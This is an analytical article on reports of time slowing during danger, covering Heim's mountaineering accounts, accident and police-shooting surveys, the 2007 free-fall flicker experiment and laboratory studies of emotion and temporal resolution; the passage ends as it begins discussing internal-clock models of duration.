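# Human experiences of time slowing down and what they reveal about subjective speed

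## What people report when time slows down

People who survive falls, car crashes and shootings often say that everything happened in slow motion and that they had a surprising amount of time to look around, think or act. "Felt slowing" here means both this experience and the later report of it. A Swiss geologist published the first collection of such reports in 1892, psychiatrists and psychologists began studying the subject in the 1970s, and some researchers have since tried to reproduce the conditions in experiments. Researchers disagree about what changes. According to the memory account, time only seems in retrospect to have slowed, because the event left unusually rich memories. According to the faster-thought account, people in danger do experience slow motion, because their thinking speeds up relative to the world. Philosophers disagree about the more basic question of whether experience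 has a speed of its own. The answer bears on whether a mind running on fast computer hardware would live through more time than a human does in the same hour.

### Heim's fall and the climbers' accounts

In 1871 Albert Heim, a doctoral candidate in geology, was leading a party down a steep snowfield on the Säntis, in eastern Switzerland, when he slipped and slid over a cliff. *The Experience of Dying from Falls* (2016), a post on the mountaineering blog One Hundred Mountains, gives the drop as more than sixty feet. Heim later wrote down what had gone through his mind, and IANDS's *The Trigger of Falling from Heights*, a web page on near-death experiences, reprints his account in English.

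He reasoned that his life depended on whether snow still lay at the foot of the wall. If he was conscious after landing, he would take out a flask of spirits of vinegar and put a few drops on his tongue. He decided to keep hold of his alpenstock, a climber's staff. He thought of throwing away his glasses before they could splinter into his eyes, but could not get his hands to them. He planned to call out to his companions at once that he was all right, so that they could recover from the shock and climb down safely. He thought he would miss the university lecture he was due to give in five days. Then he saw images of his past life, "as though on a stage at some distance from me", and a blue heaven with pink and violet clouds, before he heard a dull thud. He was unconscious for half an hour after the fall, but was able to give the lecture as scheduled.

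Heim wrote that what he felt in "five to ten seconds" "could not be described in ten times that ...". This sentence describes a quantity of thought, although later writers treat it as a classic report of slowed time. Thoughts nearly always take longer to tell than to think, and a few seconds of ordinary worry can take a minute to put into words. Heim's account doesn't describe rock or snow going by slowly. The five to ten seconds are also an estimate. A free drop of sixty feet takes about two seconds, so if Heim was right about the total, he spent most of it sliding towards the edge.

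Slowed time appears in the accounts that Heim, by now a professor in Zurich, gathered from other climbers who had survived falls. He presented them to a section of the Swiss Alpine Club in February 1892. In his summary, the victims felt no anxiety or pain. Their mental activity rose to "a hundred-fold velocity or intensity", "time became greatly expanded", and they acted with lightning speed on an accurate judgement of their situation. He put the share at 95%, but it is not obvious what that percentage counts. *Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila, 2012), by a philosopher who defends the faster-thought account, applies it to a state that includes the expanded time. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, applies it to the absence of pain and the sense of well-being, and reports that Heim compared his own sensations with the accounts of more than twenty other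 survivors. If there were only slightly more than twenty, 95% would mean all but one of them.

Heim also had a reason to stress the gentler side. *The Experience of Dying from Falls* notes that his findings had comforted a mother who lost two sons in falls, and that he was speaking to a club whose growth was bound to bring more accidents. The same post describes an exception to the reports of slowed time. Edward Whymper, an English alpinist, fell 200 feet down an ice gully on the Matterhorn in 1862. He felt every blow without pain, and a multitude of long-forgotten trivialities rushed through his head, but he wrote nothing about time slowing.

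### Surveys of people who had been in danger

Russell Noyes, a psychiatrist at the University of Iowa, and the psychologist Roy Kletti translated Heim's paper in 1972 and then surveyed survivors of accidents and other dangers. Arstila reports that of the 85 people in the 1976 study, 75% said time outside them had slowed and 68% said their thoughts had sped up. In the 1977 study of 101 people, the figures were 72% and 61%. Noyes and Kletti noted that people generally described the two together. A fourteen-year-old boy who had accidentally shot himself in the chest said his "thoughts were speeded up and time seemed stretched out". Someone narrowly missed by a train saw the engineer's face pass "like a movie run slowly". A jet pilot in the Vietnam War, whose nose-wheel strut collapsed at launch, said that in about three seconds he had recalled more than a dozen actions needed to bring the aircraft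 under control.

Slowing was more common among people who had believed they were about to die. In 1976, 80% of the 59 people who believed this reported it, against 65% of the 26 who did not. In 1977, the figures were 78% of 59 and 63% of 42. With groups this small, the fifteen-point gap in either year could be chance, but its appearance in both years is some evidence for a difference. Nearly two in three of those who did not expect to die still reported slowed time, so the belief can hardly be necessary. Arstila thinks surprise matters more, because Noyes and Kletti held that hospital patients with life-threatening illnesses do not report quickened thoughts or altered attention.

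The feeling that time has slowed usually comes with other changes. Arstila draws on Heim and the two surveys to describe a cluster in which the outside world slows greatly, thoughts speed up, and the event often seems to have lasted longer than it did. When people can act, they often do so quickly and purposefully, with their attention narrowed to whatever matters for survival. Some also report unusually sharp sight or hearing. Noyes approached these reports from psychiatry and classed them with depersonalization, a state in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings. In *Depersonalization in Accident Victims and Psychiatric Patients*, Noyes, Hoenk and colleagues (1977) suggested that the syndrome was a specific response to extreme danger or to the anxiety that goes with it.

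*When Seconds Turn into Minutes* (Taylor, 2020), the largest recent collection of detailed accounts, analysed 74 reports from 60 volunteers. It followed a pilot study of 22 reports that dealt only with accidents and emergencies. In the larger study, 40 of the experiences came from accidents and emergencies, mostly in traffic. Another 12 came from meditation and similar states, 7 from sport and games, 7 from psychedelic drugs, and a handful from grief, music and intense personal encounters. People described calm or some other positive feeling in 61 of the reports and heightened alertness in 39. In 26, they said they had had a chance to do something about the danger, often through rapid and detailed thinking. Muffled or missing sound appears in 17 reports according to the paper's table, but in 11 according to its text.

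These counts don't measure how common felt slowing is. Taylor asked on social media whether anyone had had an experience in which time "slowed down drastically", and gave accidents, meditation and psychedelics as examples, so everyone who answered had had one, and the mix of triggers partly reflects those examples. The collection is more useful for seeing how the parts of the experience relate to each other. The spray from a watering truck knocked one woman in the pilot study off her bicycle, and a gravel truck then ran over her. She estimated that less than half a second passed in between, but it felt to her like about 40 seconds. In that time she prepared herself for paraplegia, pictured herself in a wheelchair at the dances of the local university, reflected that her parents were always out of town when one of their children went to the emergency room, and worked out that her mother would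 fly up.

Some of the reports Taylor collected may describe something other than slowed time. Several people in meditation or on drugs said that time stopped or ceased to exist. *Subjective time distortion during near-death experiences* (Wittmann, Neumaier and colleagues, 2017) compares the slowing that accident survivors report with the timelessness in near-death reports. In an older survey that IANDS cites, 65% of respondents had no sense of time during a near-death experience, and only 6% found time extended.

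### Police officers after shootings

Surveys of police officers avoid the worst of the recruitment problem, because researchers approached the officers about a shooting and not about time. The surveys also offered "faster" as an answer. *Perceptual and Memory Distortion During Officer-Involved Shootings* (Artwohl, 2002) reports written answers from 157 officers in several agencies between 1994 and 1999. Slow motion was reported by 62% of them, and 17% said that time seemed to speed up. In earlier surveys that Artwohl summarises, the figures were 67% and 15% among 86 officers in 1986, and 41% and 20% among 348 officers in 1998. The criminologist David Klinger interviewed 80 officers about 113 shootings. They reported slow motion in 56% of the incidents, fast motion in 23%, and both in 2%, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Police Responses to Officer-Involved Shootings* (2006).

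People reported slow motion at least twice as often as fast motion in every one of these surveys. But in around one incident in five, officers felt time speed up under what looks like the same kind of threat. Any explanation in which danger directly slows perceived time has to account for those officers too.

The spread from 41% to 67% is harder to interpret. The lowest figure comes from the survey that reached officers soonest, within three to five days. Most of Artwohl's officers answered after a group debriefing, typically two to four weeks after the shooting, and nearly all of Klinger's incidents were more than three months old. Retelling the event may have made officers more likely to report slow motion, which would fit the memory account, but the surveys also differed in their questions and in the agencies they covered, so the comparison is weak evidence.

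The officers' other answers fit Heim's picture less well. Artwohl found heightened visual clarity in 71% of them, but tunnel vision in 79%, and 84% heard sounds as diminished, sometimes so much that they missed their own gunshots. Klinger's figure for diminished hearing was 82%. Sight seems to have gained detail in a narrow region while much else went unnoticed. These distortions also changed as an incident went on, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Police Officers' Perceptual Distortions During Lethal Force Situations*, an abstract of later work on such shootings.

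The more important discrepancy is in what people said about their thinking. Most of Noyes and Kletti's survivors said that their thoughts raced, but 74% of Artwohl's officers said that they had responded automatically, giving "little or no conscious thought" to their actions. Since 62% of the officers reported slow motion, at least 36% must have reported both. Many officers, then, experienced the world slowing down without feeling that they had plenty of time to think. This counts against the idea that felt slowing is the experience of one's own rapid thinking, though some faster process may still have been at work outside awareness.

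One of Artwohl's officers gave the most striking account of seeing more than usual. During a shoot-out, he was puzzled to see beer cans floating slowly past his face with the word "Federal" printed on the bottom. They were shell casings from the gun of the officer next to him. Reading a word on a casing in flight would be remarkable, but he mistook the casings for beer cans and may well have already known what was stamped on them.

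### How far the reports can be trusted

Survivors give all of these accounts from memory, which leaves open whether time seemed to slow during the event or only in retrospect. One would expect reports such as "it all went into slow motion" in either case, so collecting more of them does not help answer the question.

People's conviction that time slowed doesn't establish that it did. In a poll of 280 such experiences, described in Taylor's Scientific American essay *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You're in Danger*, 87% of respondents said the slowing was real and happened at the time, and fewer than 3% said it was an illusion. Taylor counts this in favour of the experience being real, but this is the kind of question sincere people get wrong. Artwohl found that 21% of officers had seen, heard or experienced something that turned out not to have happened, or to have happened very differently, and 52%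 had lost their memory of part of the event. A veteran member of a SWAT team (a police unit for high-risk operations), shown a video that contradicted him, accepted the tape but said that his own version "still feels more real to me". A video that shows who fired can't show how fast the event felt. Taylor, who experienced a motorway crash in slow motion himself, acknowledges in *In a different timeworld* (2021) that people may have thought and acted faster than normal and only afterwards interpreted this as time slowing down.

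The stories of purposeful action are also biased because only survivors can report them. If danger brings a burst of quick decisions, some good and some fatal, the survivors will mostly describe good ones. Their stories therefore do not show that slowed time saves lives, or that it evolved for that purpose. The pilot's ability to recall a dozen necessary actions in three seconds still needs explaining, but he had presumably been trained in them, and people can recall a well-drilled procedure quickly without being in danger.

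Heim estimated a hundredfold increase in the "velocity or intensity" of mental activity, but the phrase is vague and he had no means of measuring either. The surveys contain similar figures, such as a few seconds that felt like five minutes. Each of these ratios is a guess at how long the event felt divided by a guess at how long it really took. The ratios vary widely. One driver in Taylor's collection thought that a skid of 10 to 15 seconds had seemed more like 30, a factor of two or three. The cyclist's 40 seconds in under half a second is a factor of at least eighty.

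If the large factors were literally true, people would notice effects that they do not report. For example, playing a recording at a hundredth of its speed lowers a voice from 150 vibrations a second to 1.5, far below what the ear can detect. One man in Taylor's collection, who was under attack, heard his boss's shouting as if from a tape at quarter speed, but that is only a fourfold slowing. Arstila, who believes that people really do experience slow motion, also finds a literal hundredfold slowing "rather unbelievable" and takes the figure as a sign that the experience changed so much that people could no longer judge durations. This reading seems fair. The figure shows that the change felt large, and it should not be used to calculate how much time a person lived through.

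A fair amount of evidence remains after these allowances. In samples gathered decades apart and for different purposes, large shares of people who had been in sudden danger said later that the world ran slowly. Many of them also described narrowed attention and odd changes in hearing, details that someone merely repeating a figure of speech would have no reason to add. The reports establish that there is something to explain, but measurements are needed to determine what it is.

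### Slow motion and the dragging time of boredom

People also say "time went slowly" about a dull afternoon, but Arstila distinguishes boredom from the slowing reported in accidents on three grounds. Boredom builds up gradually, while the slowing in an accident sets in almost at once. Bored people do not see things move in slow motion; someone in a waiting room feels the hours drag but sees people walk past the window at their usual pace. Boredom also does not bring the quickened thought or heightened attention that accident survivors describe.

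The distinction affects what researchers can learn from questionnaires. A common tool is the passage-of-time judgement, a rating of how fast or slowly time seemed to go. Someone stuck in a queue and someone in a car spinning across a motorway might both tick "very slowly", so the rating would not distinguish their experiences. Such ratings can also change without a change in judgements of how long something lasted. Researchers studying felt slowing therefore have to ask whether *events* looked slow, which few studies of time perception do.

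### Four things that "time slowed down" may mean

Suppose someone falls about 30 metres, which takes two and a half seconds, and says afterwards that time slowed down. They could be making at least four different claims, each of which predicts a result that the others do not guarantee.

| What the faller may mean | When to test it | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| The fall lasted longer | Afterwards | An estimate above 2.5 seconds, given as a number or with a stopwatch |
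| I saw it in finer detail | During the fall | Success in telling apart flashes that blur together on the ground |
| I remember more of it | Afterwards | More correct details in recall than from an ordinary 2.5 seconds |
| I did more thinking in it | During the fall | More mental steps completed, such as sums or choices |

The first claim is about a duration estimate, a judgement of how long something lasted. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an estimate is prospective if people know beforehand that they will have to give it, and retrospective if the question comes as a surprise. Many theories trace prospective estimates to an internal clock, a hypothetical mechanism in the brain that emits pulses and counts them. According to Arstila, laboratory studies in which "time slows down" usually find overestimates of only 10 to 50%, which would stretch the fall to between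 2.75 and 3.75 seconds. A hundredfold increase would stretch it to more than four minutes. So a person who says "about three and a half seconds" has overestimated, but that estimate hardly measures what Heim's climbers were describing.

The claim about finer detail concerns temporal resolution, which is how close together two events can be and still be perceived as two. A common measure is the flicker threshold, the rate of alternation above which a flickering display looks steady. Film can be slowed down in two ways. A high-speed camera takes more pictures per second, and if perception did something similar, the flicker threshold would be expected to rise. Playing ordinary footage slowly reveals nothing new and makes the motion jerky, so a perceptual equivalent would leave the threshold unchanged. The survivor who saw the train engineer's face described this second kind of slow motion: "the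 frames progress with a jerky motion".

Memory can mimic the other three. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people typically base retrospective estimates of duration on something other than time, such as how much change they remember. If fear makes people form more detailed memories of a fall, they may infer that it lasted longer, even if it felt no slower as it happened. The same memories could leave them with the impression that they saw and thought a great deal. If memory alone explains these reports, tests made during the fall should show nothing unusual.

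Finally, a person can think more in a given time without seeing at a higher rate. An experienced chess player can consider more moves in a minute than a beginner, and a frightened climber might likewise consider more plans while flicker looks the same as usual. The faster-thought account requires this kind of gain, which is the hardest of the four to test because people in real danger are too occupied to do sums. Temporal resolution is easier to test. In 2007, experimenters gave volunteers a wrist display that flickered slightly too fast to read on the ground, then dropped them into a net to find out whether they could read it while falling.

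## Temporal resolution and the free-fall experiment

A high-speed camera can take 1,000 pictures of a hummingbird in one second. Played back at 25 pictures a second, they last 40 seconds, and the viewer can follow single wingbeats because the camera recorded wing positions that the eye blurs together. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) built their experiment on a comparison with slow-motion film. If time slows for a frightened person as it does in such a film, a display that flickers too fast to read on the ground should become readable during a fall.

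### What sets the flicker threshold

Fast events merge because the brain adds up whatever arrives within a short window, usually about 80 milliseconds, according to Stetson and colleagues. They give the example of a thaumatrope, a toy disc with a bird on one side and a branch on the other. If you spin it fast enough, the bird appears to sit on the branch. A fast-flickering lamp looks steady for the same reason.

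The flicker threshold varies considerably from person to person. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, tested 88 people aged 18 to 35 with a small light at the end of a viewing tube. By one of their more reliable methods, the average threshold was just under 50 flashes a second, but individuals ranged from 34 to 61. About 80% of the variation in repeated tests came from stable differences between people. Muth, Schipke and colleagues (2025), in *Critical flicker fusion frequency*, found a lower average of 39 flashes a second in 174 divers, who were older and were tested with a different device. One of the researchers measured himself on 85 consecutive days, and his threshold typically differed from its average by about 5%.

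A person's threshold can also change temporarily. Exercise and exhaustion affect it, and some researchers use it to gauge how alert the brain is, so fear could plausibly raise it. The known changes are small, though. In most of the diving studies that Muth and colleagues review, pressure and breathing gases changed the threshold by 2 to 12%.

If the eye set the limit on temporal resolution, no change in the brain could raise it. Stetson and colleagues argue that the eye does not set the limit, because the nerve cells leading out of a cat's retina can follow about 100 flashes a second. Muth and colleagues put the limit of the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the human retina below 50 flashes a second, and attribute fusion to the merging of those cells' responses. On either view there was room for improvement in the free-fall experiment, because the digits became unreadable at 20 to 30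 alternations a second.

### The drop

Stetson and colleagues built a wrist-worn device with two small grids of lights, each showing one digit. Each grid alternated between a lit digit on a dark background and the same digit dark on a lit background. Anyone can read the digit when the images alternate slowly, but when they alternate quickly, they blend into an evenly lit square, whatever the digit.

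The experimenters first measured each person's threshold on the ground. They started with a slow alternation, and after each correct reading they changed the digits and shortened the period, the time one alternation takes, by 6 milliseconds. The threshold was the period at which the person failed three times in a row. It averaged 47.4 milliseconds for the 13 people tested by day and 33.4 for the 7 tested at night, presumably because the lights stood out better in the dark. Each presentation lasted about two seconds, nearly as long as the fall would.

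A winch then raised each volunteer, in a harness, to the top of a 46-metre tower at an amusement park in Dallas. The device on the volunteer's forearm was now set to a period 6 milliseconds shorter than that person's threshold. The volunteer dropped backwards for 31 metres, which took 2.49 seconds, and landed in a net. One experimenter stayed on the platform to check that people kept their eyes open, and the team excluded one woman who closed hers for the whole fall. The other 19 named the two digits after landing, guessing if they had to. Each scored 100% for getting both digits right, 50% for one and 0% for neither. Guessing alone would average 10%.

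Seven of the volunteers used a stopwatch to estimate the length of the fall before and after their own drop, and the second estimate was on average 36% longer. To predict how accurate the volunteers would be during the fall if their vision had sped up by the same 36%, Stetson and colleagues shifted the curve that related accuracy to flicker rate in the ground tests. The predicted accuracy was 79%. The volunteers scored far below that, and if the prediction were right, the probability of such a shortfall by chance would be less than two in a million. They also did no better than people who went through the same procedure without falling.

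The paper reports two p-values for the comparison with the people on the ground, 0.86 in a figure caption and 0.98 in the main text, and does not explain the difference. Neither is close to statistically significant, so the discrepancy does not change the conclusion. But a high p-value does not show that two groups are equal. Nineteen people read two digits each, for a total of 38 readings, so an improvement of ten percentage points would mean only about four more digits read correctly. Random variation could easily hide an effect of that size.

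Both the fallers and the people on the ground beat the 10% expected from guessing, although the display ran faster than their measured limits. Popular accounts tend to simplify this result. Nautilus' *When Bad Things Happen in Slow Motion* (2014), for example, reports that nobody could make out the digits. Stetson and colleagues suggest that practice or movement helped, since successive pictures land on different parts of the retina when the device jolts and become easier to separate. Some fallers moved the device involuntarily as they hit the net, so the experimenters gave the wrists of the people on the ground a small jerk to match.

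This precaution dealt with one way falling might make the digits easier to read, but falling could also have made them harder to read. The volunteers had to find and hold a display on their forearm while dropping backwards, and the paper states only that they kept their eyes open for "at least part" of the fall. The angle of the display could matter too. When Muth and colleagues had 24 divers in masks look at a light whose beam came in at a 30-degree slant, the average flicker threshold dropped from 37.7 to 30.7. Poorer viewing might therefore have cancelled out a modest sharpening of vision, leaving the scores level with those on the ground.

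### The smallest change the test could detect

The device's settings allow a rough estimate of how much vision would have had to speed up. By day, the display's average period was 41.4 milliseconds, and the average threshold was 47.4 milliseconds. Vision would have had to run 14% faster for the display to look as slow as one at the threshold. At night, when the display's average period was 27.4 milliseconds and the threshold was 33.4, vision would have had to run 22% faster.

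These figures are minimums, because the threshold was a rate that people already could not read correctly. The last rate they had read correctly was one step slower, so the speed-up needed for reliable reading lies between the last two rows of this table.

| Average values | By day (13 people) | At night (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Last period read correctly | 53.4 ms | 39.4 ms |
| Threshold (three failures) | 47.4 ms | 33.4 ms |
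| Display during the fall | 41.4 ms | 27.4 ms |
| Speed-up to bring the display to the threshold | 14% | 22% |
| Speed-up to bring it to the last period read | 29% | 44% |

The fixed step of 6 milliseconds required a proportionally larger improvement from people with sharper vision. Someone tested at night with a threshold of 24 milliseconds would have needed temporal resolution at least a third higher. Smaller gains would have helped very little, because accuracy on this kind of display drops from good to poor within about 3 milliseconds. Temporal resolution could have risen by 5 or 10% in every faller without showing up in their scores.

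If the volunteers' vision had run at even twice its normal speed, the daytime display would have looked as slow as one with a period of 83 milliseconds, and most of them would have read it at a glance. Accident survivors describe time slowing by a factor of several or more. If a perceived slowdown that large came from the eye and brain taking in more images per second, and these volunteers experienced it, the experiment would have detected it.

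### Where the 36% comes from

The prediction of 79% is based on the stopwatch estimates, which are the weakest part of the study because they came from only 7 people. The difference is statistically significant at p < 0.03 on a one-tailed test, which counts only an increase as evidence. A two-tailed test would double the p-value, which might then exceed the usual cut-off of 0.05. A one-tailed test is defensible here because there was good reason to expect an increase, but with so few people it leaves little margin for error.

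The comparison is also odd. In the abstract, Stetson and colleagues describe it as being between a person's own fall and other people's falls, but according to their methods section, each volunteer watched someone else drop and then imagined dropping, pressing the stopwatch at the imagined release and landing. After the real fall, the volunteer replayed it from memory and timed it in the same way. The imagined fall averaged 2.17 seconds and the remembered one 2.96 seconds.

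The real fall lasted 2.49 seconds, so people overestimated their own fall by about 19%. The rest of the 36% arises because they had imagined the fall as too short. Arstila offers two reasons why they might have imagined it that way without any slowing of time. First, people tend to underestimate how long a task will take before they do it. Second, when people in an experiment imagined the second hand of a clock moving, they gave shorter estimates if they pictured the clock farther away. The volunteers had just watched a fall from a distance, so they may have imagined a distant one.

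The 36% figure still has some merit. If people's stopwatch estimates of brief events normally come out short, the right baseline is a calm estimate of the same event rather than its actual duration. An imagined fall is an attempt at such a baseline. A second event of the same length, which people lived through calmly and then replayed, would have been better because both estimates would have come from memory.

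The choice between the two figures affects what the experiment ruled out. If vision had sped up by 19% instead of 36%, the average daytime display would have looked like one with a period of about 49 milliseconds, barely above the threshold, and the average night-time display would have remained just below it, so many volunteers would still have failed. The very small p-value for the shortfall from 79% is therefore evidence against a speed-up of about a third, but much weaker evidence against one of about a fifth.

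The volunteers' remembered falls may have averaged longer than the true 2.49 seconds only by chance. Stetson and colleagues report an average of 2.96 seconds with a spread of 0.51 seconds, but don't say what the spread measures. The difference from the true duration is right at the edge of significance if the spread is a standard deviation, and well within what chance would produce if it is a standard error. The second estimate was also not purely retrospective, although Stetson and colleagues treat it as such, because people who had already timed an imagined fall could have guessed that they would be asked to time the real one.

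This weakens the contrast that made the study famous, between a fall that seemed a third longer and vision that stayed the same. It doesn't affect the finding about the digits, which does not depend on the stopwatch. Stetson and colleagues concluded from the contrast that subjective time has separate components, and suggested that rich memories make the fall seem longer afterwards.

### Whether the fall was the right test

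Arstila doubts that the volunteers experienced slow motion. Heim and later Noyes and Kletti described it as a reaction to sudden danger, whereas these people had chosen an amusement park ride, and those who gave duration estimates had watched someone else survive it. Asking the volunteers whether time had slowed would have addressed this doubt, but the paper on the experiment does not report that anyone did. If time had not slowed for them, their failure to read the digits is not evidence about people who do experience slow motion.

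The closest the paper comes to an answer is a remark that the volunteers said their fall had "seemed to take a very long time". This is some evidence of an unusual experience, since the fall lasted only 2.49 seconds. But they could have said this whether the fall seemed to happen in slow motion or just seemed long. The paper also doesn't include ratings of how frightened they were.

The objection about surprise seems weaker. Some of the people in Taylor's collection experienced slowed time in sport or meditation, without sudden danger, so surprise cannot be essential. If felt slowing were as common among people dropping backwards off a tower as among those of Noyes and Kletti's survivors who had not expected to die, around 12 of the 19 would have felt time slow. Twelve people reading the digits at the predicted 79% would have raised the group's average noticeably. Nobody knows the true number,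 though a yes-or-no question to each participant would have established it.

Another objection is that the display tests only the early stages of visual processing. Arstila cites a distinction between fast and slow limits in human vision. The fast limits, at around 50 milliseconds, belong to early stages that detect flicker and simple motion. The slow limits, at around 200 milliseconds, belong to later stages, such as those that recognise words or combine colour with shape. Survivors describe a change in their whole experience, including their thoughts. Their later processing could speed up while the early stages still blurred the digits as before.

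Arstila goes further and argues that higher temporal resolution alone would make the world seem to speed up. Someone whose eyes delivered more pictures per second, but who could not take them in any faster, would feel overwhelmed, as viewers do when an action film cuts too quickly between shots. But finer sampling probably would not feel like rapid cutting, because neighbouring pictures of the same scene differ very little. Television at 100 pictures a second looks smoother than television at 50, but not faster.

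However, the comparison with television exposes a gap in the original reasoning. Slow motion in the hummingbird film depends on a slow replay as well as a fast camera. If the same 1,000 pictures a second went live to a screen that could show them all, the bird would appear to fly at its ordinary speed. Higher temporal resolution is therefore not enough to make the world look slow. It isn't necessary either, because ordinary footage also looks slow when it is played slowly. The brain would need some counterpart to the slow replay, and a flicker test does not measure that.

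One could reply for Stetson and colleagues that fear might speed up everything, including early vision, in which case the digits should have become readable. Arstila considers this reply and answers that faster thinking would then explain the experience, whether or not vision also became sharper. That seems right, but an account that says only that thought speeds up, and that early vision may stay the same, makes no prediction about the wrist display. The free-fall result therefore can neither support it nor count against it. The result does count against the simplest account of slowed time, in which a frightened brain works like a high-speed camera.

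### Frightening faces and pictures in the laboratory

Kobayashi and Ichikawa (2023), in *Emotional response evoked by viewing facial expression pictures*, point to two practical weaknesses of the free-fall test: the display did not stay at a fixed place in the person's field of view, and each person had a single attempt lasting about two and a half seconds. In a laboratory, experimenters can hold a participant's head still, repeat the measurement hundreds of times and detect changes of a few per cent, but they mostly use photographs, which evoke much milder emotion than a fall.

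Some of the better evidence for an effect comes from *Emotion-Induced Trade-Offs in Spatiotemporal Vision* (Bocanegra and Zeelenberg, 2011). Participants briefly saw a fearful or a neutral face and then tried to detect a tiny gap in a ring or a very short interruption in its display. After a fearful face, they were worse at detecting the gap but better at detecting the interruption. The improvement was modest. Kobayashi and Ichikawa report that people caught 92.1% of the interruptions after a fearful face and 88.4% after a neutral one. Participants' d′, a score that allows for how readily someone answers "yes" and is zero for guessing, rose from about 3.0 to 3.3. The benefit disappeared when the faces were upside down, which makes emotion harder to recognise. This suggests that the expression mattered and not just the pattern of light and dark.

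Bocanegra and Zeelenberg explain the trade-off by two sets of cells in the visual system, one that responds quickly but coarsely and another that responds slowly but in fine detail. They propose that emotion shifts the balance towards the quick set. If the same happened in an accident, people's vision would become slightly faster but less sharp, which fits poorly with the unusually crisp detail some survivors recall.

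Attention also affects temporal resolution. In a second set of experiments, Bocanegra and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Emotional cues enhance the attentional effects on spatial and temporal resolution*, asked 20 people whether a dot shown for a tenth of a second had gone dark for 10 milliseconds in the middle. Fearful faces improved performance overall, accounting for 27% of the otherwise unexplained variation (partial eta squared = 0.27), a large effect by the usual conventions. But the interruption was harder to see when a single face next to the dot drew attention to that spot than when faces appeared on both sides. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.25 for neutral faces and 0.76 for fearful ones. People in danger tend to fix their attention on the threat, so their temporal resolution might get worse where they are looking.

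An experiment with photographs of dangerous scenes gave a result that did not hold up. In *Emotions Evoked by Viewing Pictures may Affect Temporal Aspects of Visual Processing*, Kobayashi and Ichikawa (2016) briefly switched a colour picture to black and white and measured how long the switch had to last for people to notice it. People noticed shorter switches in pictures of dangerous scenes than in pictures of safe ones. They also judged the dangerous scenes to last longer, but the two effects were not significantly correlated.

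Nomura and Yotsumoto (2018) repeated the resolution test in *Failure to Replicate the Increased Temporal Resolution Induced by Images* and got the opposite result, with better detection in the safe pictures. They traced the effect to colour saturation. A vivid picture changes more than a pale one when it loses its colour, so the original result may have reflected differences between the pictures rather than changes in the viewers' temporal resolution. FORRT's *Emotions Evoked by Viewing Pictures may Affect Temporal Aspects of Visual Processing*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this one attempt and records it as failed.

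In experiments published in 2023, Kobayashi and Ichikawa tried to remove this problem by using photographs of the same four people with different expressions, so that the pictures differed less in colour and brightness. A face appeared in colour for a second, then in faded colour for 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the viewer reported whether it had faded. In the 15 people whose data they analysed, the threshold for noticing the fading was lower for angry, fearful and joyful faces than for neutral ones (partial eta squared 0.23). In a further experiment with another 15 people, it was lower for angry faces but not reliably for sad ones. The data for the angry faces were 25 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none (a Bayes factor of 25). The pictures that people found most arousing also tended to have the lowest thresholds.

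Judging by the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, the threshold was only about 1.5 milliseconds lower for angry or fearful faces (29.1) than for neutral ones (30.6), a gain of around 5%. The experiments also have two weaknesses. First, although thresholds fell, d′ did not change in any of the experiments. Kobayashi and Ichikawa attribute this to the difficulty of the task, which kept d′ low and made differences hard to find. The second weakness is in the control condition, which showed the faces upside down. Kobayashi and Ichikawa found no statistically significant differences there and concluded that emotion, not the image, produced the original effect. But the midpoints for upside-down angry and neutral faces are still 1.3 milliseconds apart, almost as much as when the faces were upright. Most of the gap closed only for fearful faces.

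Taken at face value, a gain of 5% is compatible with the free-fall result, because the fallers would have needed at least 14%. It would also be far too small to explain what survivors describe, since a fall of two and a half seconds would contain the visual detail of about 2.6 ordinary seconds.

Other experiments have found no gain, or a loss. In *Effects of Emotional Facial Expression on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Processing*, a conference report, Kobayashi and Ichikawa (2019) showed a face for half a second, then two brief squares separated by a short interval. A fearful face made the interval harder to detect when the squares appeared where the face had been, but not when they appeared above it. In *A Simulated Visual Field Defect Impairs Temporal Processing*, Khodami and Battaglini (2025) had 25 people judge whether they had seen one flash or two. In normal viewing, people needed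 a gap of about 35 milliseconds to see two flashes half the time, whether the face shown beforehand was angry, happy or neutral. The gaps varied in steps of 10 milliseconds, so the experiment was not ideal for detecting a change of 1 or 2 milliseconds. But if the benefit of emotion depends on the exact timing and position of a photograph, it is hard to see how that benefit could produce slow motion throughout a car crash.

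People may still *feel* that they see more moments in an unpleasant scene. The Association for Psychological Science's *Appetizing Imagery Puts Visual Perception on Fast Forward* describes experiments in which people watched pictures fade and rated how smooth or choppy the fade looked. They reported finer-grained changes in negative pictures than in positive ones. But these ratings measure an impression, and someone can feel that they see more steps without being able to tell more of them apart.

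Nobody seems to have repeated the free-fall test. *The mind's clock in sport*, a 2026 review, still cites it for the finding that resolution does not improve, though it wrongly says the fall lasted about two minutes. Virtual reality can now frighten people more safely and for longer. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat* (2024), 44 people moved through a large virtual environment at a simulated height of 200 metres. Time seemed to pass more slowly for those whose skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, was higher. The researchers recorded passage-of-time judgements and time estimates, so it is unclear whether anything *looked* slow. A stronger version of the 2007 test would show people a flicker display in such a setting, vary its rate over many trials, and ask them each time whether events had appeared in slow motion.

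## Duration estimates: the internal clock and memory

The seven volunteers who timed their remembered fall from the Dallas tower overestimated its duration by about half a second on average. People can estimate a duration by keeping some kind of count during the event or by working it out afterwards from what they remember. Counting errors happen during the event, but errors in reconstruction can arise entirely afterwards. If the volunteers' error came from reconstruction, their estimates are no evidence that anything about time changed while they were in the air.

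### Counting pulses

In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland noticed that his feverish wife counted out seconds too fast, and he proposed that a chemical process in the brain serves as a clock. *Opposing Subjective Temporal Experiences in Response to Unpredictable and Predictable Fear-Relevant Stimuli* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes the version of this clock that psychologists now use most. In this model, a pacemaker emits pulses, an accumulator collects them, and a switch between the two lets pulses through only while the person is timing something. The brain then estimates the interval's length by comparing the total with remembered totals from earlier intervals.

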